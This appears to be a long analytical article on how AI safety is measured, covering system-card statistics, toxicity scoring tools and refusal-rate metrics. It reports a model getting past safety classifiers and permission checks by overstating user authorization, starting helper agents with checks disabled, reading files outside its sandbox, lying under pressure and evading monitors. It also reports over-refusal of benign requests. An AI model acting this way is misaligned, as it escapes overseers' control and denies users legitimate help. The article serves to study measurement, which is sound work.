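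In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a file, hoping the model will follow them. The measured success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted by attempt or by scenario. The automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in about 1 attempt in 49, but it succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, or 45% of them. The rate per attempt matters more to a user who meets one random attack, while the rate per scenario matters more to a company whose attacker will keep trying. Anthropic publishes both rates, which is better than publishing only the lower one.

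Even the model name attached to a figure can mislead. In the same test without the extra protection, Anthropic's classifiers rerouted most requests sent to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of those that received a valid response. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published success rate of 9.26% therefore describes the product fairly but gives almost no information about the new model. Readers can know this only because Anthropic explains the rerouting.

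The card also contains evidence that companies do not look only at what is easy to measure. Anthropic tested long conversations as well as single messages, and had separate evaluations for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. To find misaligned behavior, such as lying or evading oversight, it had experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand and generated tens of thousands more for targeted tests. This work takes considerable effort, and much of it concerns behavior that a toxicity score would not detect. But Anthropic did most of it before release, in situations it had set up. The tests show that the company can measure such behavior, but not how much of this work continues once the public is using the model.

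### What "fewer than 0.01%" means

The figure for internal use comes closest to deployment monitoring. Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. All this happened in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure includes only what Anthropic found in the completions it monitored, so it doesn't establish that the model almost never misbehaves.

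Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, offer a way to test such conclusions. They argue that people often compare systems using data gathered for monitoring or legal compliance, which was never meant for comparison. Their example is self-driving cars. California has published how often test cars "disengage", meaning that the automated system gives up control or a human takes over. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in heavy traffic, even if its car is worse. The state says that the reports are not direct comparisons between companies.

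Lin and colleagues describe four kinds of mismatch between a figure and the claim people base on it: construct, exposure, domain and capture. All four apply to Anthropic's figure.

A construct mismatch occurs when a measure covers less than the claim based on it. Anthropic's 0.01% figure counts only attempts to get around safeguards. It leaves out lying, for example, though the same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often goes along with instructions to state things it knows are false.

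An exposure mismatch occurs when a rate's denominator includes cases where the behavior could not have happened. For example, a model can only work around a block when it meets one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors 10 million completions and finds workarounds in 900 of them, a rate of 0.009%. If the model met a block in only 20,000 of those completions, the rate among them is 4.5%. The first rate measures how common workarounds are in the logs, but a safety researcher probably wants the second, which measures how often the model responds to a block by working around it.

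The rate also depends on whether it is counted per completion or per task, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each task takes 200 completions and contains at most one workaround, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 completions could mean that nearly 2% of tasks contain a workaround.

A domain mismatch occurs when a figure comes from one setting and the claim is about another. These completions come from use inside Anthropic. Employees of an AI company work with different tools than the general public and probably ask for different things. A low rate of workarounds in their use is weak evidence that the rate is also low when people ask a chatbot about their health.

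Capture is the mismatch most relevant to the streetlight effect, because the figure includes only what the monitor noticed. If the monitor has a recall of 10%, the true rate is ten times the measured one. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what its written reasoning shows. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A lower count could mean either that a model behaves better or that it has become better at hiding.

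Lin and colleagues note that the company that runs a system usually has the best data on it but also has an interest in the result. They think the company's figures can still be useful. Waymo, for example, knows how many miles its driverless cars have covered, so researchers could compare the crashes in 7.14 million miles of driving with estimates for human drivers. Public crash reports alone couldn't support that comparison. Lin and colleagues recommend that companies explain their definitions and methods and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can.

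They propose an "evaluation contract". Before using the data, an evaluator writes down the claim and what it would take to support it: what is being measured, out of how many opportunities, in what setting, how cases are found, and who can check. With invented numbers, a version of Anthropic's figure that met these conditions might read: "In August, a permission check blocked the model in 5,000 tasks by our staff. Our monitor found that it tried to get around the block in 3% of them. The monitor caught 80% of the attempts we staged as a test, and an outside group rechecked a sample." A reader could use these details to estimate the true rate. If real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, a recall of 80% would put it closer to 4% than 3%.

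The same questions apply to a count of banned accounts. It can rise because more people misuse the product, because the product has more users, or because the company has bought a better classifier. Lin and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and they say more study is needed on how well it transfers from cars to other kinds of AI. The mismatches transfer easily, but the right denominator may be harder to find for a chatbot, because its exposure has no natural unit like the miles a car drives.

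### What companies know but don't publish

Companies know more than they publish, and the system card contains unusual evidence of this. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment section was fair. The model judged the draft accurate and unusually candid, but named several omissions. Two were observations of worrying behavior, which Anthropic said it couldn't describe without the approval of outside partners. The draft's list of blind spots also left out some gaps that staff had identified, such as limited testing for certain rare but serious behaviors. A company's own model is a source to treat with caution, though Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions.

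Other documents fill in some of what a system card leaves out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with separate parts on automated monitoring after the fact, evaluations of that monitoring, and important limitations. Anthropic therefore monitors more than the harmful requests and refusals covered by the table of test prompts. The appendix concerns use inside the company, however, where privacy is less of an obstacle and Anthropic controls the computers.

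Anthropic says its internal evaluations missed several recent incidents that outside evaluators caught, including one in which the model read files outside the closed environment where it was supposed to work. It also admits that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. Both are expensive to test, so the thin coverage is what we would expect from the streetlight effect.

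Developers also see little of how their models are used inside other companies' products. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that they learn about this use only if the other company passes the information on. A gap in a developer's report about such use may therefore mean that the developer has no information to publish.

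The NIST team found that human factors came up more in its workshops than in published papers, and security came up less. This gives a rough idea of what the literature as a whole leaves out. However, Rao and colleagues counted individual remarks for the workshops, while for the literature they counted papers with at least one relevant passage, so a paper that mentions security once counts as much as a paper entirely about it. They also built their list of papers from an initial 23 by following citations and collecting suggestions from participants, so it isn't a random sample.

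Despite these weaknesses, the comparison, like the survey of release reports, suggests that publications cover attacks and offensive content better than what happens to ordinary users. One reason may be that many people don't yet know how to study what happens to these users. Rao and colleagues found a wider range of unsolved problems for human factors than for the other kinds of monitoring.

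## Toxicity scores and what they measure

Developers' release reports cover offensive content in more detail than other topics, and toxicity scores are a common way to measure it. The best-known source is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Websites send it their readers' comments, and it returns a number between 0 and 1 for each. The service is free and responds in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Researchers made it their standard tool for measuring offensive language, including language produced by AI models.

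Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring tool, will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a separate tool as one reason. Perspective's influence will last longer, because the most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Both tools are good at recognizing insults, but they can miss harmful text that offends nobody and flag offensive text that does little harm.

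### How a score is made

Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The company asks people to rate comments against this definition. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released about 1.8 million comments rated for Jigsaw. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

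A comment's toxicity label in the Civil Comments dataset is the share of raters who chose "Very Toxic" or "Toxic", so if 7 out of 10 did, the label is 0.7. Comments usually had ten raters, and some had more than 100, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Others had fewer. For example, Hugging Face's page on the data, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, shows a comment ending "Really great idea, well done!" that was rated by four people. None of them chose "Very Toxic" or "Toxic", so its label is 0.

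A model then learns to predict the label from the text. During training, a formula penalizes it for predictions that are far from the label. For a label y and a prediction p, a common choice is:

penalty = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

When 70% of raters object to a comment (y = 0.7), the penalty is smallest if the model's prediction p is also 0.7, so the model does best by predicting the share of raters who would object. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the service that was trained with a penalty of this type. The training data had 38 million records, with far more in English than in any other language.

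A Perspective toxicity score estimates the share of people who would find a text toxic, not how much harm the text does. Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" with a score of 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. A threat that only half the raters understand could therefore score lower than a mild insult that everyone recognizes.

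The label also depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, with other factors held constant. That difference would raise a 30% chance to about 41%. Participants who regularly saw others being harassed were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had become used to harassment.

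Hartmann and colleagues found other problems in how Jigsaw turned its definition into a score. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the rating instructions accepted either one. Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it, and uses only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. The limit matters little for a short comment on a news story, but a chatbot's answer can be several times as long, and abuse in its third paragraph might not change the score.

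### What a score of 0.8 means

Hartmann and colleagues dispute the documentation's suggestion that 8 out of 10 people would object to a text that scores 0.8. They report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to fit a set of texts in which half were toxic, which is very different from real traffic.

Suppose 80% of the texts that score 0.8 in such a set are toxic, or four for every harmless one. Now suppose only 1 in 100 of a chatbot's answers is toxic, so harmless answers outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. If toxic and harmless texts are each as likely to score 0.8 as before, 99 harmless answers will get that score for every four toxic ones, so only about 4% of the answers that score 0.8 will be toxic.

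A company can't work out how many toxic answers its chatbot gives by adding up toxicity scores. It would have to ask people to rate a sample of the chatbot's own answers and check how often they rate an answer toxic at each score.

### Turning many scores into one figure

A company with millions of scores needs to summarize them, and which model looks safest can depend on the summary it chooses. In this invented example, three models each answer the same prompt five times.

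| Model | Scores of its five answers | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.23 | 20% | 0.95 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.55 |

Model A is the most toxic by mean score, model C by the share of answers scoring above 0.5, and model B by its worst answer. The ranking by share also depends on the threshold. If the company raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, model C's share falls from 40% to zero, while model B's stays at 20%.

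The mean toxicity score is a poor way to find rare failures. If a chatbot gives a million answers and 100 of them are abusive, each scoring 0.95, they raise the mean by less than 0.0001. One compromise is to average only the highest-scoring tenth of the answers. Zhou (2026) did this with 2,000 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. The mean was about 0.003 for all the answers and about 0.02 for that tenth.

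Researchers often report the worst toxicity score among several answers to a prompt, or how often at least one answer passes 0.5. Both figures depend on the number of answers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original test generated 25 answers to each prompt, but HELM, a public ranking of language models, generates five. If each answer has a 1% chance of passing 0.5, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five answers (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 22% with 25. The same problem arises in live use if a company records the worst score in each conversation, because a long conversation has more chances to produce a high score.

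### When the scoring model changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every update. It had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but users could not keep using an old version.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them offensively. In the published scores, which date from before September 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic. In February 2023, it rated only 11,676 of the same openings as toxic.

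The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM had scored its 37 models at different times, so Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' answers with the current version of Perspective. Twenty-four models changed rank by share of toxic answers. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models with the lowest toxicity barely moved.

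If a company used Perspective to monitor a chatbot and the chatbot's toxicity rate halved, the company couldn't tell from the rate alone whether the chatbot had improved or Jigsaw had updated the scoring model. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts, because any change in those scores would come from the scoring model.

### Claims that go beyond the tool

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were general critiques. Another 83 tested Perspective or compared other systems against it. The remaining 140 used it as a tool: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter the text that language models learn from, and 61 to evaluate the models.

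Some of these papers used toxicity scores to study toxicity, as Jigsaw intended. Others used them to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of AI models, without explaining why the score would be a good proxy. Hate speech targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and it can be polite. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 score Perspective reached at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, so a monitor would get that score if, for example, a third of its flags were right and it found a third of the uncivil tweets.

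A mistake in the tool can also spread from one stage of a model's development to another. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to a harmless phrase that gay people use about themselves. A developer filters its training data with Perspective, so pages with the phrase disappear and the new model rarely uses it. If the developer then tests the model with Perspective, the model scores better because it rarely uses the phrase. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity when researchers train a classifier on Perspective's scores and then use Perspective to evaluate it.

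They base this argument on a literature search and qualitative evidence, so they don't measure how much bias the circularity adds. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be just as bad or worse.

### Polite harm and harmless rudeness

The same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sends them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sister might send it to protect a surprise present, while an unknown adult might send it to isolate the child. A tool that scores only the text must give both messages the same score. The paper also cites a study of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children, in which much of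 what the groomers wrote was praise, small talk and questions about the other person's life.

Insults can also be indirect. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li et al., 2025), a survey of safety tests, describes several datasets that show this. ToxiGen, for example, contains subtle hate speech and harmless statements about minorities, and several existing classifiers had trouble telling them apart. Its creators used a classifier to help generate difficult examples, so the results probably exaggerate how often classifiers make this mistake on ordinary text. ToxicChat is closer to deployment because it uses real questions people asked chatbots. Models trained on older datasets, mostly of social media posts, did badly on it.

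Toxicity scores are also too high for some harmless text. An early version of Perspective gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", possibly because of a pattern in Jigsaw's data. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality, so a model could learn to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity.

Borkan and colleagues tested this with simple artificial sentences. They measured how often a harmless sentence that mentioned a group got a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence from the rest of the data. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective ordered the pair correctly only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. After Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, this rose to 91%. For "gay", it rose from 57% to 84%. The improvement was much smaller on real comments of all lengths.

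### Dialects and languages

The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019). Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Part of the problem came from the raters, who were significantly less likely to call these tweets offensive when they were told the dialect.

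Later work suggests that the problem continued. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, Detoxify and several tools that rate the emotional tone of a text, using YouTube posts, Twitter posts and interviews. Most of the tools were biased against African American English expressions. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English.

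A company that used these scores to measure abuse by its users could therefore find more of it among Black Americans even if everyone behaved the same. If it then sent reviewers wherever the scores were highest, Black users would also get more scrutiny.

The same company would have trouble comparing countries. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It can also rate Hindi text as less toxic than it is. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive word that scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English. With a threshold of 0.5, only the English insult would count as toxic.

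### Scores near the ceiling

A score that can't go above 1 gives little help in ranking the worst texts. Zhou ran Detoxify on answers from Mistral-Nemo, an open language model, and published three that scored close to 1. A description of an argument between passengers and a driver scored highest, at 0.9978, followed by a character's violent remark about a live-streamed murder at 0.9956 and a football fan's complaint about a losing team at 0.9951. All three contained swearing, which Detoxify treats as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, according to its documentation.

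Scores clustered near 1 can also mislead statisticians who study extreme cases. In Zhou's analysis, this clustering made some models appear to give far more extreme answers than they did. Zhou fixed this by replacing each score s with ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which has no upper limit and spreads out scores near 0 and 1. On this scale, the complaint gets about 5.3 and the argument about 6.1. The conversion makes the statistics more reliable but keeps the texts in the same order, so the argument still ranks above the remark about murder. A company that wants to deal with the most serious cases first would need another measure of seriousness.

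### What toxicity scores do well

Toxicity scores work well on plain insults. In Borkan and colleagues' artificial test, the later version of Perspective almost always scored toxic sentences higher than harmless ones about the same group, even for the groups it handled worst. The sentences were deliberately easy, but many real insults are easy too. Perspective also did better than academic models at finding hate speech in realistic tests, although Hartmann and colleagues add that it still performed very poorly.

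Toxicity scores are cheap enough to compute for every message, and they reduce how much abuse human reviewers have to read. Pozzobon and colleagues note that reading it can cause lasting psychological harm. As long as the scoring model stays the same, a text gets the same score each time, while a tired reviewer might change their mind. If an update made a chatbot start insulting people, its toxicity scores would probably rise within hours.

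Perspective's website, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, suggests using the scores to give people feedback as they write comments, help moderators review comments and let readers filter them. In these cases someone can usually notice a wrong score. That is less likely when a company publishes an average of millions of scores as a measure of safety.

### From one score to a list of categories

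Newer moderation tools usually rate several kinds of harm separately. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, has thirteen categories, including types of harassment, self-harm and violence. Separate ratings are more useful than a single toxicity score because a company can respond differently to a threat and to a message about suicide. These tools can also recognize some polite messages as harmful, such as a calm request for instructions to hurt someone.

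The categories don't solve the problem of silent retraining. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the name of OpenAI's service always refers to the latest model, so the model behind it can change. Operators can keep a fixed copy of Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma and write their own rules in its instructions, but then two companies that both report "harassment" may mean different things.

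Recent tests show that these tools still have trouble with meaning, and more trouble in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual classifiers. Each system and individual native speakers had to tell harmful statements from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The system did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The tests did not cover grooming, scams or coercion, because the researchers knew of no public test set with suitable pairs of messages in any language.

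If a company reports only false alarms, the language its classifier handles worst can appear to get the fairest treatment. A classifier that never flags anything in Arabic has no false alarms in Arabic, but it also misses all the abuse.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 ways to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a harmful request is itself harmful. It counted an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person asking. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. Language models acting as judges often overrated empty answers, in which the chatbot agrees to help but gives no useful information. Older methods that count the words an answer shares with a known harmful answer did better, but they would be hard to use in live monitoring because they need a harmful answer to compare with.

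Even a perfect classifier measures only the categories on its list. When the chatbot congratulated the man who had stopped taking his tablets, it wasn't harassing him or encouraging violence. If he had written that he wanted to die, a self-harm category might have caught it, but he wrote that he felt clearer. Without a category for dangerous medical advice, the company would count zero cases whether this happened once or 10,000 times. An operator of Llama Guard could add a rule about medication without labeling thousands of examples, but would have to think of the rule first.

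## Refusal rates and what they measure

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer. Developers report versions of it in their system cards, and software can compute it easily once someone has decided what counts as a refusal. But the rate is hard to interpret. If a chatbot's refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, the chatbot may have become more careful with dangerous requests, it may have started turning away harmless ones, or its users may be asking for worse things.

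### How software detects a refusal

The easiest method is to search each answer for stock phrases. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious retraining, uses six: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". An answer that contains any of these counts as a refusal, even a recipe that says "you can't go wrong with basil". If the chatbot had told the man who stopped his tablets that it's important to talk to his doctor, that would have been a good answer, but it would have counted as a refusal.

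Phrase matching also misses refusals that use other words, which may not contain an apology. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's account.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as easier to reproduce than the verdicts of a commercial language model, and cites a study in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators. But the method works only if the model refuses in the usual words. On a model not yet trained to follow instructions, phrase matching found refusals in 0.4% of answers, while a classifier found them in 3.2%.

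Some researchers build a separate list of refusal phrases for each model. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they collected the answers that each model repeated most often, checked by hand which were refusals, and searched all the answers for the same wording. This identified about 72% of the answers as refusals, and a language model sorted the rest. Such a list fits only one version of one model. If an update changes "I can't assist with that" to "That's not something I'll do", the measured refusal rate falls even though the model refuses as often as before.

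Researchers can also train a classifier or ask a language model to judge whether each answer is a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the classifier WildGuard with phrase matching on answers to 450 test prompts. Where the human annotators agreed with each other, WildGuard matched their judgment on 96.3% of answers and phrase matching on 90.0%. Over all the answers, with annotator disagreements settled by majority vote, WildGuard matched the human judgment on 89.5%. The difficult answers asked for clarification or offered partial help, and people disagreed about them too.

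A judge model needs rules for unclear cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the judge counts a vague deflection as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. These rules are sensible, but another team could choose different ones and get a different refusal rate from the same answers.

Refusal rates are sometimes wrong because a judge model mislabels answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with biology research. In a side experiment, one of its three judges applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the answers it saw, although those answers had real content and many were long and technical. When these labels counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of requests with no standing instructions but only 77.2% when instructed to refuse if in doubt, as if the safety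 instruction had made it less cautious. Excluding the faulty label, the refusal rate was 15.0% without the instruction and 31.1% with it.

Some refusals don't appear in the model's answers. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that declines in words and a surrounding system that blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. On tasks with written answers, GPT-5 mostly declined in words, while most of Gemini 2.5's refusals came from the system. A company that searches only its model's answers for refusals would miss the blocked requests or record them as technical faults.

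As with toxicity scores, small errors matter more in live use, where refusals are usually rare. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are refusals, a phrase list that catches them all but wrongly flags 3% of the other answers will give a refusal rate of about 4%, and about three out of four flagged answers won't be refusals.

### Two models that refuse half of everything

Even a perfect count of refusals mixes good ones with bad ones, which researchers call over-refusals. For example, when someone asked Meta's Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), it declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 21 open models, reproduces this answer.

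Three formulas separate the two kinds of refusal:

refusal rate = refused requests ÷ all requests

over-refusal rate = refused harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests

J = (refused harmful requests ÷ all harmful requests) − over-refusal rate

The last is Youden's J, a statistic from medicine that measures how well a test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One refuses exactly the harmful requests, and the other refuses each request with a 50% chance.

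| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Refuses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

A model that refused every harmless request and helped with every harmful one would also have a refusal rate of 50%, but its J would be −1.

Real models also vary a lot in how well they choose which prompts to refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (r = −0.03). On one set of prompts, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.16%.

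### What RefusalBench found

Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to compare requests that differ mainly in how dangerous they seem. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. All three prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign prompt names an ordinary human protein, and the borderline prompt names one from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from an especially dangerous pathogen, and the same knowledge could be used for research or harm. In May 2026, the researchers gave each of 19 models every prompt five times, and a panel of judge models classified the answers.

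The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models. The first J compares dual-use prompts with benign ones. The second replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse.

| Model | Refusal rate, all prompts | Benign prompts | Dual-use prompts | J (dual-use) | J (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
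| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but ranks 13th by the first J, because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 rises from seventh by refusal rate to first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.6, but none of the additional refusals were of dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of those. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 refused, 21 were benign, and J fell by about two thirds.

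J depends on what the tester counts as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth when dual-use requests count as harmful and second when they don't, because it recognized openly harmful requests but usually gave at least some help with dual-use ones. It isn't clear that it should have refused them. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, and the dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether refusals of these prompts were justified.

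J also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Grok 4.20 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused far fewer benign prompts, although it let through 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and Opus let through none. With equal numbers of benign and dual-use prompts, Opus does better if a missed dual-use request is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a refused benign one, which a biosecurity agency might well believe.

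RefusalBench was written entirely by employees of a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, from the point of view of people who build biological research tools on these models. A refusal can halt a whole automated project for them, so the writers have a reason to stress the disruption, though they did publish their code and most of their data. Their figures also describe products and not models alone. Of the refusals by Anthropic's four models, 99.8% cited safety policy, which suggests that standard replies or filters around the model produced many of them.

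### Partial help

A yes-or-no refusal metric cannot record that an answer helped with part of a request. The judges in RefusalBench chose from five labels, and marked 52.8% of all answers as full help, 15.8% as partial help, 1.1% as indirect refusals, 29.1% as direct refusals and 1.3% as non-responsive. The overall refusal rate is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if everything short of full help counts.

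The paper defines its main metric in more than one way. The choice of definition hardly changes the order of the models, but it can change a single model's figure considerably. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts if direct and indirect refusals count, and 31.0% if direct refusals and non-responsive answers count.

Some models responded to dual-use prompts most often with partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 64.3% of the time. DeepSeek R1 refused none of these prompts but gave only partial help in 36.2% of its answers. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth. Refusal rates alone make these nine look much like Amazon Nova Pro, which helped fully with 96.2% of the prompts.

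Weidener and colleagues have not yet analyzed how dangerous the partial answers were. A partial answer might be harmless background information or a complete procedure with a warning attached. A safety team would want to know which, but can't learn this from the refusal rate or the "partial help" label.

### Harmless answers that aren't refusals

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request often doesn't give harmful help either. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to several OpenAI models and to five scientific agents built on each model. When the agents ran on GPT-6-Luna and the requests were plainly worded, explicit refusal rates ranged from 8.7% to 64.7%, but the rates of harmful answers were all between 1.3% and 2.7%. The agent that refused least often also had the lowest rate of harmful answers.

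That agent may have been bad at chemistry. An answer can be harmless because it is incomplete or wrong, and the study's totals don't show what the remaining answers contained. The same agent running on an older model, GPT-5.2, refused 18.7% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 50.0%. Both refusal rates were low, but the agent gave very few harmful answers in the first case and many in the second. The study used a phrase list to detect refusals and judge models to assess harm, so some of the mismatch may come from the tools.

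In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests together with a web page and required answers in a particular language. They examined 200 answers in Chinese or Hindi that a judge had labeled non-harmful, all from four small open models. Only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% cited the language as the problem or were unusable, and the remaining 8.5% looked at least partly harmful on a second reading.

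An automated judge did this sorting, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Some vague answers may also have been deliberate evasions. If they don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%. In larger models, most of the harmless answers were refusals. But a company that counted every harmless answer as a success would include those a small model gave only because its Hindi was poor, and the model could give more harmful answers when its Hindi improved.

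*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between refusal and ability. The researchers asked 32 models to design toxic proteins, then used software to predict whether each result was a plausible protein and whether it was toxic. Ten models refused nothing, yet the share of their answers that passed both checks ranged from 0% to 24.4%, mainly because some models were much better at designing proteins. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and still had about the same share of passing answers as DeepSeek-V3, which refused none.

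Across all 32 models, refusal rates had almost no correlation with this predicted danger (ρ = −0.05). Very high refusal rates were informative, though, because the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had shares of 1.1% or less. The shares come from computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

### Safe completions

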